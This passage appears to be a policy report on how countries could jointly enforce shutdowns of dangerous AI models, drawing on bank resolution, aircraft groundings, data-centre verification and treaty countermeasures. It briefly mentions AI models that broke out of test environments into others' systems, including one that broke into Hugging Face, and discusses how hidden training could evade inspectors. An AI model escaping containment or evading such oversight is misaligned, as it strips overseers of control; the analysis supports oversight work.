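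But the EU judges held that EU legislators could require worldwide removal of links, because a link seen abroad can still harm someone in Europe. They also held that national authorities could order worldwide removal in particular cases after weighing the rights involved. The argument about harm from abroad is stronger for an AI model that can attack a European hospital from anywhere. However, the AI Act regulates the EU market and does not expressly require withdrawal elsewhere, so a court would probably limit an ordinary withdrawal order to Europe. An international agreement could provide the cooperation procedure that the judges found missing.

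Australia's attempt to have posts hidden worldwide failed faster. On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in Sydney. The next day the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, gave X 24 hours to take all reasonable steps to remove 65 posts containing an 11-second video of the attack. X blocked the posts for users with Australian internet addresses, but the commissioner wanted them hidden worldwide because many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make them appear to be abroad. A judge granted a temporary injunction on 22 April.

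Three weeks later the same judge, Geoffrey Kennett, refused to extend the injunction. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), he accepted that the law aimed to protect everyone physically in Australia, including people using VPNs. But he held that hiding the posts from the whole world was not a "reasonable" step, because each country would normally decide what X could show its own residents. Parliament would have had to clearly give the commissioner that power. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce the injunction, and Kennett thought courts should hesitate to make orders that nobody can enforce. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

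Kennett also doubted that the injunction would achieve much, because people could still find the video on other platforms. That objection would be weaker for a hosted model that runs only on its developer's servers, and stronger for an open-weight model with thousands of copies.

Shutdown orders differ most clearly from takedown orders in what blocking by location can achieve. Hiding a video from Australians largely protects them from it, but an AI agent that is blocked for Australian users could still break into an Australian hospital's computer systems at an American user's request. A regulator therefore has a better reason to demand a worldwide shutdown than a worldwide takedown, but a shutdown would also deprive many more people abroad of something they use.

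In *US Federal Court Rejects Global Search Order* (2017), the digital rights group EFF warned that orders like Canada's would encourage courts in less free countries to censor the internet for everyone. Tomlinson answers that courts in China or Iran could already make such orders, whatever Canadian judges do. They do have that power, but a government that ignores foreign orders will have trouble persuading others to obey its own. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by listing the dangers that justify a worldwide stop and ruling out a model's political views as a reason for one.

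### Laws against obeying foreign orders

Google might have won in British Columbia if American law had forbidden it to remove Datalink's sites. Some governments have passed such laws, known as blocking laws.

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and extended it in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran. The statute forbids EU companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, bars EU courts from enforcing decisions based on those laws, and lets companies sue for losses the laws cause. A company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying a listed law can ask the Commission for permission to comply.

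The EU's blocking statute can force companies to choose between violating it and risking losses in the United States. When Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with an Iranian bank, the bank argued that the company was obeying American sanctions. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that the bank could use the statute to challenge the termination, but that German judges had to weigh the losses Telekom Deutschland might suffer in the United States.

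American export controls on AI models are not in the annex, though the Commission could propose to add them. If they were added, an American developer's Dublin subsidiary could break European law by cutting off customers to obey an order like the one against Fable 5.

China's commerce ministry issued its own rules in 2021 to cover foreign measures that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. Companies must report such measures within 30 days, and the ministry can then forbid them to comply. The ministry could use these rules if the EU ordered DeepSeek to stop serving customers in Indonesia. They fit an order about European customers less well, since no third country would be involved. China's Data Security Law also requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency, which could delay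 access to a model's activity logs.

The United States has a narrower law, the SPEECH Act of 2010, which bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that do not meet First Amendment standards. R Street's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act* notes that Congress passed the SPEECH Act unanimously.

Some state legislators want to go much further. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer who had told the British regulator Ofcom that its letters were legally void in America (Reason, 2026), proposed the GRANITE Act on his blog. Wyoming's version would have barred state courts from enforcing foreign judgments against protected speech and let Americans sue the foreign governments responsible. According to Tech Policy Press' *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come*, it would also have stopped state employees from helping foreign authorities in such cases,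 even under legal assistance treaties.

The bill failed on 3 March (LegiList, *Wyoming GRANITE Act*, 2026), but a legislative committee has been working on a new draft. The draft covers foreign judgments in which protected expression is a substantial factor (Wyoming Legislature, 2026). It probably would not cover an order against a model that can break into computers, but it might protect a model whose political answers a foreign government disliked. The restriction applies "except as provided by federal law", so a federal statute carrying out an AI agreement would prevail.

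A law like Wyoming's would protect a company only in the state that passed it. ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026) supports the idea but concedes that it would not stop foreign regulators from fining American companies that operate abroad.

The Trump administration has mostly put pressure on foreign governments instead. In February 2025 the president told officials to consider tariffs against countries that fine or heavily regulate American technology companies. That December the State Department barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted Europe's rules for online platforms. The Supreme Court ruled against the president's emergency tariffs, but older trade laws still allow tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

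In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned major technology companies that complying with foreign governments' demands might break American consumer law if it meant censoring Americans or weakening their security. It would be hard to accuse a developer of deceiving its customers if it openly withdrew a dangerous model, but its lawyers would still have to consider the risk before applying a European order in the United States.

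### Pressure without a foreign court

Governments often enforce their orders against foreign companies without help from foreign courts. Brazil did so against X in 2024 by acting on the company's local market, assets and staff, without involving an American court. X had refused orders from Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes to block certain user accounts. In August it closed its office in Brazil, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative there. Moraes had the platform blocked across Brazil and froze the local bank accounts of Starlink, another company controlled by Elon Musk. The court took money from both companies to pay X's fines. By October X had blocked the user accounts, appointed a new representative and paid the rest of what it owed, and Moraes let it return.

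A supplier can also give an order effect outside the jurisdiction that issued it. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, an American company, then cut off Nayara's access to its email and other services in India because it did not want trouble in Europe. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

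AI developers that rent their servers are exposed in the same way. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer that breaks the law or creates a security risk. A regulator could therefore pressure the provider, which may have more property and customers in the regulator's country than the developer does.

These methods fail against companies with little to lose. Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU and says the Dutch fine is unenforceable. The Dutch regulator responded by investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

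OpenAI and Anthropic are much more exposed than Clearview because they have offices and many paying customers in Europe. But a developer could decide that a model is worth more than a small country's market and leave that country. It might also keep a model for internal use without offering it to anyone there.

### A European order against a model served from Japan

Suppose a Californian developer serves a model to customers worldwide from an American cloud company's data centre in Osaka. The European Commission finds that the model can break into hospital networks and orders the developer to withdraw it.

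Without an agreement, European users would probably lose access first. The developer could block European internet addresses and close accounts with European billing details. Some people would still get in through VPNs or American apps built on the model. If the developer refused to comply, the Commission could fine it, and national courts in the EU would help collect the money from its EU bank accounts. The developer could challenge the order in the EU courts, but would have to comply in the meantime unless the judges suspended it.

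The servers in Osaka would keep running. Japanese courts can recognise the final judgments of foreign courts in civil cases, but the Commission is not a court. Japanese courts are also wary of enforcing foreign punishments. In 1997 Japan's Supreme Court refused to enforce the punitive damages in a California judgment against a Japanese company because it considered them similar to a criminal fine. Japanese officials could informally ask the cloud company to stop hosting the model. Japanese companies often follow such requests, but an American company might not.

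The Commission's order would not affect American users unless the developer chose to stop the model for everyone. Most American states have laws for recognising foreign money judgments, but these exclude fines and penalties, and the order would not be a court judgment. The developer might still comply worldwide to protect its European business. If it complied only in Europe, an American customer could still use the Osaka servers to attack a hospital in Lyon.

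With an agreement, the result would depend mainly on the United States. Suppose the EU, Japan and the United States had each promised to stop a model within 24 hours of a finding by a joint panel, and passed a statute to carry this out. The European Commission would take its evidence to the panel. If the panel agreed, an American authority would order the developer to suspend the model. The developer could switch off the service in Osaka from California, and users in all three places would lose access together.

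If the developer refused, Japan's authority could order the cloud company to cut off the servers. Blocking the developer in Europe and seizing its assets there would then be needed only if that order failed. The developer could still challenge the orders in each country's courts. If an American judge suspended the American order, Japan's order would keep the Osaka servers off, but the developer could move the model to a data centre in Texas. The agreement should therefore cover new copies of the model as well as the servers already running it.

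Suppose the United States had signed the agreement but Congress had never passed the statute. Japan could switch off the Osaka servers, and the developer could lawfully restart the model in Texas, unless another American law stopped it. The United States would be in breach of the agreement, but the hospital in Lyon would be no safer.

The parties could instead promise to recognise one another's orders without a joint panel. A treaty can override the usual rule against enforcing foreign public law, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes, and many governments already collect taxes for one another under treaties. Direct recognition would be faster, because Japan would not have to reconsider the evidence before acting. But the United States would have to let European officials stop an American company's model in America, so it would probably accept the arrangement only for short suspensions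 and with a right to refuse.

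## Arrangements for honouring foreign safety decisions in banking and aviation

Bank and aviation regulators often act on emergency decisions made in other countries. Governments have written special rules for both fields, so regulators do not depend on ordinary courts, which would usually refuse to enforce a foreign regulator's order. Those rules suggest how countries could honour one another's AI shutdown orders, and how much freedom they would want to keep.

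### Why a failing bank needs foreign courts

A large bank holds thousands of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Most let either side end the contract early if the other fails. After the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, most of its counterparties ended their contracts within weeks. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which writes the industry's standard contracts, calls these rights to end contracts early a key challenge in planning for the failure of some large banks.

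Many countries have since let their resolution authority, the public body that takes over a failing bank, briefly suspend termination rights. During this suspension, called a stay, the authority can sell the bank's business or rebuild its capital before the counterparties can end their contracts. The bank must still make its payments, so the counterparties lose little by waiting.

A stay may not be enforced abroad if the contract is under foreign law. Suppose a failing German bank has an interest-rate contract with an American fund under New York law. The German authority announces a stay on Sunday, and the fund tries to cancel on Monday. A New York judge would normally apply New York law to the contract, and might hold that a German official cannot change it. If enough foreign counterparties cancelled, the bank could collapse even though the stay was valid in Germany.

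The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from the main economies, adopted a standard on bank failures in 2011. The standard, *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), has kept the same core text since then and calls for a quick and transparent way to give effect to foreign measures. A host country can recognise the foreign measure or take a matching one under its own law, provided the home authority treats creditors fairly.

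In exceptional cases, the host authority can also act alone if the home authority does nothing or ignores the host country's financial stability, but it should notify and consult the home authority first. G20 leaders endorsed the FSB's standard, but it is soft law, so each country still has to write these rules into its own legislation.

### Recognition by statute

Under the European Union's directive on failing banks, member states recognise each other's decisions almost automatically. If the Dutch authority transfers a bank's assets to a buyer, the transfer takes effect in Spain too, and Spanish creditors can challenge it only under Dutch law.

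A Swiss or American decision gets weaker treatment. Where the bank has business in several member states and their authorities already sit together in a joint body, they try to decide jointly whether to recognise it. Otherwise each decides for itself. Article 95 lets an authority refuse if it considers that:

- recognition would harm financial stability in a member state;
- it needs to take separate action on the bank's EU branch;
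- creditors in the EU would fare worse than similar creditors in the bank's home country;
- recognition would impose a material cost on the member state's public finances;
- the effects would conflict with national law.

The last ground is broad enough to weaken the others, because a member state can keep or pass a conflicting law. The articles on recognition also set no deadline for an answer. If an authority agrees, it can use its own powers to stop counterparties from leaving, so in practice a domestic order carries out the foreign one.

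EU authorities can require whoever controls a failing bank to take every step needed to make their orders effective in another country. If an order is still highly unlikely to take effect there, the authorities must drop it for the assets concerned, and any order they have already made is void for those assets.

### Recognition by contract

The FSB's *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* (2015) set comprehensive statutes as the goal but describe contracts as critical until countries pass those statutes. A bank and its counterparties can agree in advance to respect a foreign stay. The New York judge in the German example would then be enforcing the fund's own promise, as courts routinely do in contract cases.

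Renegotiating thousands of contracts one by one would take years, so ISDA wrote a protocol that changes the existing contracts between everyone who signs it. The first version took effect for 18 banks on 1 January 2015 (ISDA, 2014). A broader version, which also covered securities lending, launched with 21 major banks (ISDA, 2015), and by November 2024 ISDA listed 400 parties.

Investment funds had less reason to sign, since they would be giving up a useful right, so in 2017 American regulators began requiring the largest banks to put similar terms in their contracts. A fund that refused these terms would then have trouble finding a large bank to trade with. The EU now also requires its banks to include them in financial contracts governed by non-EU law. Since Brexit that includes English law, which many derivatives use.

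Contractual recognition can also fail if the home country changes its rules. In 2016 the European Commission proposed new powers to freeze a troubled bank's payments. ISDA (2017) warned that this might entitle signatories to opt out of the protocol, because they had agreed to the law as it then stood.

### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Credit Suisse came closer than any other bank of its size to testing these arrangements. In October 2022 its customers were withdrawing up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had begun meeting intensively with British and American authorities that summer, through a crisis management group like those the FSB's standard recommends for each of the largest banks.

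The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes the plan for Credit Suisse, under which FINMA would have converted more than 50 billion francs of the bank's debt into shares. The plan needed cooperation from the UK and the US because some of the debt was governed by English law and American investors held a significant part of it. FINMA gave the foreign authorities English translations of its draft order while its lawyers were still working on the German text. It circulated near-final documents on 18 March 2023, and the foreign authorities were ready to support the plan.

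The next day the Swiss authorities chose a takeover by UBS instead, because they thought it had a better chance of calming the markets. No foreign authority had to recognise the conversion, so the case does not show how foreign courts would have treated it. The FSB concluded that its framework was sound because it had given the Swiss a workable alternative, but the FSB was reviewing its own framework. There is better evidence that the preparation was useful, since it cut the time FINMA needed to carry out a resolution to five days, from between seven and ten.

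Converting bonds into shares still carried a legal risk in the United States. American law would have treated the conversion as a sale of securities, which a company must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. The SEC does not confirm exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse had to rely on its own lawyers' opinion. FINMA invited the SEC to join the crisis management group in November 2022 and worked with it on the preparations, but this could not remove the risk. The FSB later listed compliance with securities law among the unfinished work.

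An AI agreement could face the same problem. If the American AI authority recognised a Japanese order, the developer might still be liable under American consumer or contract law for cutting off its customers. The statute implementing the agreement would have to protect the developer from that liability.

A court in the home country can also cancel the original decision. As part of the rescue, FINMA had Credit Suisse write off other bonds with a face value of about 16 billion francs. In October 2025 a Swiss court held that the write-off lacked a sufficient legal basis, and FINMA said it would appeal. Countries required to honour a foreign shutdown order would need to know in advance whether their own orders would lapse if a court in the home country struck down the original.

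### Aircraft certificates

Every aircraft on an international flight needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country where it is registered. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention of 1944 requires other countries to recognise that certificate if the requirements for issuing it meet the convention's minimum standards. A Kenyan airliner can therefore land in Paris without a French inspector first approving its design.

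An American court has enforced Article 33 against the US government. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979, killing 273 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model and banned foreign DC-10s from American airspace. European regulators cleared their own DC-10s weeks before the FAA did, but the ban kept them out. British Caledonian and other airlines sued. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that the ban had breached Article 33, because the United States had to accept the foreign certificates unless the countries that issued them had fallen below the minimum standards.

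The convention therefore protects permission to fly but does not oblige countries to follow a foreign grounding. An AI agreement that copied Article 33 would be dangerous, because it could force a country that feared a model to accept another country's approval of it. A recognition clause for AI should cover orders to stop a model but leave each country to decide whether the model is safe to use.

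Under a separate procedure for safety warnings, the state of design (the United States, for Boeing aircraft) must send mandatory safety information to the countries where the aircraft are registered. Each country must either adopt the information or assess it and take appropriate action. Since 2003, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has automatically adopted most safety directives from the state of design unless it decides otherwise.

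Countries that trust each other's engineers accept more of each other's safety decisions through bilateral agreements. Under the US-EU aviation safety agreement, in force since 2011, each regulator accepts much of the other's certification work and can concentrate on the parts of a design that concern it. Either side can still act immediately against a danger.

### The 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another 737 MAX, flown by Lion Air, had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. China and Indonesia grounded the model on 11 March. The same day, the FAA told foreign regulators that it still considered the aircraft airworthy.

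Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU stopped 737 MAX flights on 12 March. The FAA said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft and that no foreign regulator had given it data to justify doing so. Canada stopped flights the next day, citing satellite data that suggested similarities between the two flights. Hours later the FAA also grounded the aircraft, citing refined satellite data and new evidence from the wreckage.

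| | Stopped flights | Cleared the aircraft to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | 6 September 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March 2019 | 26 February 2021 |
| United Kingdom | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

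The FAA was the last of these regulators to ground the aircraft but the first to clear it. EASA cleared it ten weeks later and China more than a year later, though no Chinese airline carried passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023. EASA's conditions also differed from the FAA's. EASA let pilots silence a false stall warning by cutting power to it and temporarily banned some precision approaches, while the FAA had done neither.

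Despite mutual recognition, countries made their own decisions about grounding the 737 MAX and letting it return. They were free to ground aircraft on their own registers. Several also banned foreign-registered 737 MAXs from their airspace while the FAA still considered the model safe, which might not have been allowed under the American court's 1981 reasoning. No government appears to have challenged those bans under the convention.

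The FAA could fairly say that it had waited for evidence and that the first countries to act had very little. But in December 2018, before the second crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Congress made the estimate public only in December 2019. Regulators deciding whether the FAA's instructions were enough should have had the estimate a year earlier.

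### Product recalls

Regulators of consumer goods share warnings without promising to follow them. EU countries use the Safety Gate system to warn one another about products such as toys with loose magnets or chargers that overheat. They sent more than 4,000 alerts in 2024. Authorities that receive an alert look for the product in their own shops and decide what to do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a website since 2012 that collects recalls from around the world, but a recall listed there has no legal effect in other countries.

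EU law goes further for many products covered by common safety rules. If one country's authority finds a product non-compliant, the others must presume that it is, unless one of them reaches the opposite conclusion through its own investigation. A country that does nothing is therefore treated as agreeing. This default would be useful for AI because a regulator with no engineers available during an incident would not delay the response.

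### What a recognition clause for AI would need

No government appears to have proposed a clause under which countries would honour one another's AI shutdown orders. What follows is an inference from the rules for banks and aircraft, and parts of it would be controversial.

The parties would first need to know whose orders to honour. The obvious choice is an authority in the developer's home state, since it can most easily reach the people who control the model's weights. But the 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on that authority alone: a home regulator may trust a company too much because it knows it well, or may be reluctant to hurt a national champion. Every country should therefore keep the power to stop a model on its own territory after telling the home authority, as the FSB recommends for banks.

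The home authority would have to send its evidence with the order, including the relevant activity logs, test results and a precise description of the model versions covered. Developers and intelligence agencies will resist sharing some of this. EU bank regulators exchange confidential information only with foreign authorities whose secrecy rules they consider equivalent to their own, and AI authorities could adopt the same condition. After *Kadi*, the order would also need a summary of reasons for the developer.

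A host authority could refuse to honour the order only on a short list of grounds, and would have to give reasons in writing. A reasonable list might be that:

- stopping the model would itself endanger people, for example in a hospital that depended on it;
- the home authority had not sent its evidence;
- the order treated foreign users worse than domestic ones without a safety reason;
- the order was aimed at the model's political views.

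This list leaves out conflict with national law, the broadest ground for refusal in the EU's bank rules. If it were included, a government could refuse every order because it had never passed the necessary statute. Countries would have to change their laws before joining, though their courts could still strike down an order that violated the constitution.

The US order against Fable 5 in June 2026 would have failed this test. The Commerce Department never published its evidence, and the order applied to all foreigners but no Americans. Another country could have refused to enforce it on the third ground, and also on the second if the US had kept the evidence from its partners. That seems right, because a government that wants foreign help in stopping a model should be willing to stop it at home.

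Recognition of a foreign order would need two time limits. The host authority might have 24 hours to refuse the order, with silence counting as acceptance. The recognised order would then expire after a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, unless the host had examined the evidence and issued its own order. This is longer than an EU bank stay, which lasts only until midnight at the end of the next business day, because investigators need more time to find out why a model broke into a computer system. The recognised order should also end early if the home authority withdraws the original or a court there annuls it.

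The fifth element is a shutdown clause in contracts. A cloud company in Osaka would agree to switch off a named model when it received a recognised order, and its customer would agree not to sue for the interruption. Many cloud contracts already allow the provider to suspend service, but this is weaker than a duty to do so. Developers could put the same duty in licences for companies that run copies of their models. Governments would have to make these terms compulsory, as they did with banks, because a cloud company that accepted them voluntarily might lose customers to one that did not.

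Contracts do not bind someone who steals a model's weights. An open-weight licence could include a stop term, but the developer could seldom enforce it.

### The missing standards

The best argument against such a clause is that banking and aviation had shared standards before they honoured foreign decisions. The Chicago Convention makes recognition conditional on minimum standards, and engineers broadly agree on how to test a wing. Bank regulators had the Basel rules and then the FSB's standard before they asked the industry to respect foreign stays. AI regulators have no agreed test for when a model is too dangerous to run, so a country could be asked to shut down a model that its own experts considered safe, based on a test they did not trust.

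The Chicago Convention took effect in 1947, two years before its parties adopted international airworthiness standards under it, so governments at first had to recognise certificates before those standards existed. This was possible partly because national regulators had already spent decades inspecting aircraft. AI institutes have only a few years' experience of testing frontier models.

An AI shutdown also differs from a bank stay in that it cuts people off from something they use, whereas a stay keeps contracts running. This makes the objection persuasive against recognising indefinite withdrawals, which regulators should not do until they agree on tests and have some experience of using them. The objection is less persuasive against recognising a stop of a few days after a model has broken out of its test environment and into someone else's computers, because regulators do not need a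 common theory of AI risk to see that this is an emergency.

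## Holding governments to the agreement

A government could publicly accept a shutdown order but let the developer keep running the model in secret. The other parties would have to discover the breach, prove it, and find a lawful response strong enough to persuade that government to comply.

### What inspectors could check

The Soviet Union long objected to inspections on its soil. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre looks the same from above whichever model it runs. Inspectors for an AI agreement would need to go inside, or at least install instruments there.

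Researchers have proposed several checks for data centres that a government has declared. Scher and colleagues want each site's power use, heat and network traffic measured continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that the parties jointly watch every gate through which chips could enter or leave, and estimates that this could be ready in under two years. As a precedent, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, from 1988 to 2009 and checked what came out of it.

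*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that inspectors compare a building with its design plans to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. They could also count the chips on a site and compare the total with suppliers' records. No government appears to have accepted any of these checks for AI.

A model offered to the public is easier to check, because an inspector can open an account and question it. The developer might be offering a suspended model under a new name, but an inspector with a copy of the suspended model's weights could compare the two sets of answers. Researchers at Stanford made this kind of comparison in 2024 for 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had published. Inspectors cannot use this method on a model that only the developer's staff use, like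 the one that broke into Hugging Face.

### What experiments have shown

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Software learned the patterns of current during permitted activity (idling or answering requests) and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted activity.

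Two other teams in 2026 instead gave their software labelled examples of training to learn from. Kimpson reports that both reached at least 97% accuracy but did much worse against some disguises that were not in those examples. Kimpson's method avoids that weakness but needs a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the software may later fail to flag hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip runs while they record.

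These are laboratory results. The model in Kimpson's test had 168 million parameters, while the largest models have thousands of times more, and a real data centre holds many thousands of chips.

All three teams were also trying to detect training. To verify that a hosted model had been suspended, inspectors would need to know that the chips had stopped running that particular model, which is harder to tell from an electric current. In an emergency, they could use a cruder method. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors can have the power to a declared site cut and then check that it stays off. This would also stop every other model on the site.

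### Data centres that nobody has declared

The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think that public information could eventually account for all but roughly a million.

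Large data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. The table shows why size matters. Its last column assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits training to 10²⁴ operations.

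| Chips | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of its size | About three days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel | About a month |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Between nine and ten months |

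The smallest site that satellites reliably find is about 600 times larger than the draft's 16-chip limit for unmonitored sites. Running a suspended model also takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a government could probably keep using it secretly in an ordinary office building.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice. A worker at such a site would be more likely to expose it than a satellite, which makes the whistleblower channels promised in the Paris Declaration more useful than they first appear.

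### Proving it

If a sensor alarm shows that a chip was doing something unexpected, the accused government could answer that its developer was running a different model or testing new software. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party with doubts about another's compliance demand an inspection anywhere on that party's territory. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No party is known to have used this procedure since the convention took effect in 1997, partly because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

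Without an inspection, the accusers might have only indirect evidence. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 people died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the area, and concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. A tribunal hearing an AI dispute could reason similarly if a developer had deleted activity logs that its government was supposed to preserve.

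The accusers must also connect the breach to the state. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a company's conduct counts as the state's only in limited cases, for example if the state directs or controls it. A developer that secretly defied a suspension would usually be acting for itself. Its government would still have breached an obligation of result, but might have met an obligation of conduct by issuing the suspension order and prosecuting the developer.

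### Countermeasures

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote its articles on state responsibility as a statement of general law, and courts treat most of them as customary international law. A state in breach must stop and make full reparation for the injury, and an injured state can demand both. A secret AI programme might injure every other party to an agreement, because the articles treat all the other parties as injured when a breach radically changes their position, as when one country rearms while its treaty partners disarm.

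If the demand fails, an injured state may take countermeasures, which means that it stops performing one of its own obligations to the state in breach. Articles 49 to 53 set conditions:

- The aim must be to make the other state comply, and the measure should be reversible as far as possible.
- The injured state must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
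- The measure must be in proportion to the injury.
- It may not involve force or affect fundamental human rights or the protection of diplomats.
- It must end when the other state complies. It must also pause if the breach has stopped and a court with binding powers has the case.

If the United States let a developer keep running a model suspended under an agreement, Japan could respond by withholding landing rights it had promised to American airlines. Japan could not justify restarting one of its own suspended models as a countermeasure, because that would also break its promise to the other parties, which had done nothing wrong.

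Governments have used landing rights to enforce agreements before. In 1978 France stopped Pan Am from switching to a smaller plane in London on its flights to Paris. The United States threatened to end Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and arbitrators later found that the threat was not clearly disproportionate. In 1992, after Hungary had abandoned a joint project to dam the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river to run a power station by itself. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that this response was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

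It is unclear whether states that have not been injured can also take countermeasures, because Article 54 of the International Law Commission's text mentions only their right to take "lawful measures". Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and lawyers still disagree about whether the law of countermeasures allowed it. An AI treaty could avoid that dispute by stating that every party may respond.

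The ban on force rules out bombing a data centre as a countermeasure, however dangerous the model inside it. Unless the state concerned consented, an attack would be lawful only if the Security Council authorised it or the attacker had a valid claim of self-defence. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to build weapons, the Council unanimously condemned the attack.

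Governments would probably start with steps that need no legal justification, such as cancelling a summit or ending chip sales that no treaty requires them to allow.

### Suspending the treaty, and going to court

A party can also respond to a breach by suspending or ending the AI agreement itself. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one state materially breaches a treaty between two states, the other may suspend or end it, in whole or in part. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Letting a suspended model run would almost certainly qualify, but a late incident report might not.

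If a treaty has more than two parties, the others must agree unanimously to expel the violator or end the treaty. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can suspend its own obligations toward all parties if the breach radically changes every party's position. This last exception fits an AI moratorium well. If China resumed a banned training run, the United States could resume its own without asking the other parties, and the agreement could collapse within days.

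A party that suspends a treaty too early is itself in breach. Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty on the Danube dams, partly because of the planned diversion of the river. The river was not diverted until October, so the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had acted prematurely and that the treaty was still in force.

Most such disputes never reach a judge. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, in the treaty, in a special agreement or in a general declaration. Fewer than half of the UN's members have made such declarations. China and Russia have none in force. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, during the *Nuclear Tests* cases, and the United States ended its own after Nicaragua sued it in 1984. In 2005, a year after losing *Avena*, the United States also left the protocol that had let Mexico bring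 the case. An AI treaty could include consent to the Court's jurisdiction, but the United States and China would probably insist on opting out.

### Leaving the agreement

Under the Vienna Convention, a state can leave a treaty as its terms allow. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state can leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give 12 months' notice. A state that leaves remains responsible for breaches it committed beforehand.

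Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, had such a clause. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and in January 2019 displayed the missile's launch canister and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The next month the United States suspended its obligations, citing Russia's breach, and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended that August without any court having examined the evidence, and Russia kept the missile.

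A government could give six months' notice of withdrawal, let a developer prepare its chips and data in that time, and start a training run on the day the treaty stopped binding it. The drafters could require a longer notice period, continue inspections throughout it, and state that models suspended before the exit stay suspended afterwards. A government determined to leave might ignore these terms, but it would then be in breach and the other parties could take countermeasures.

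### States outside the agreement

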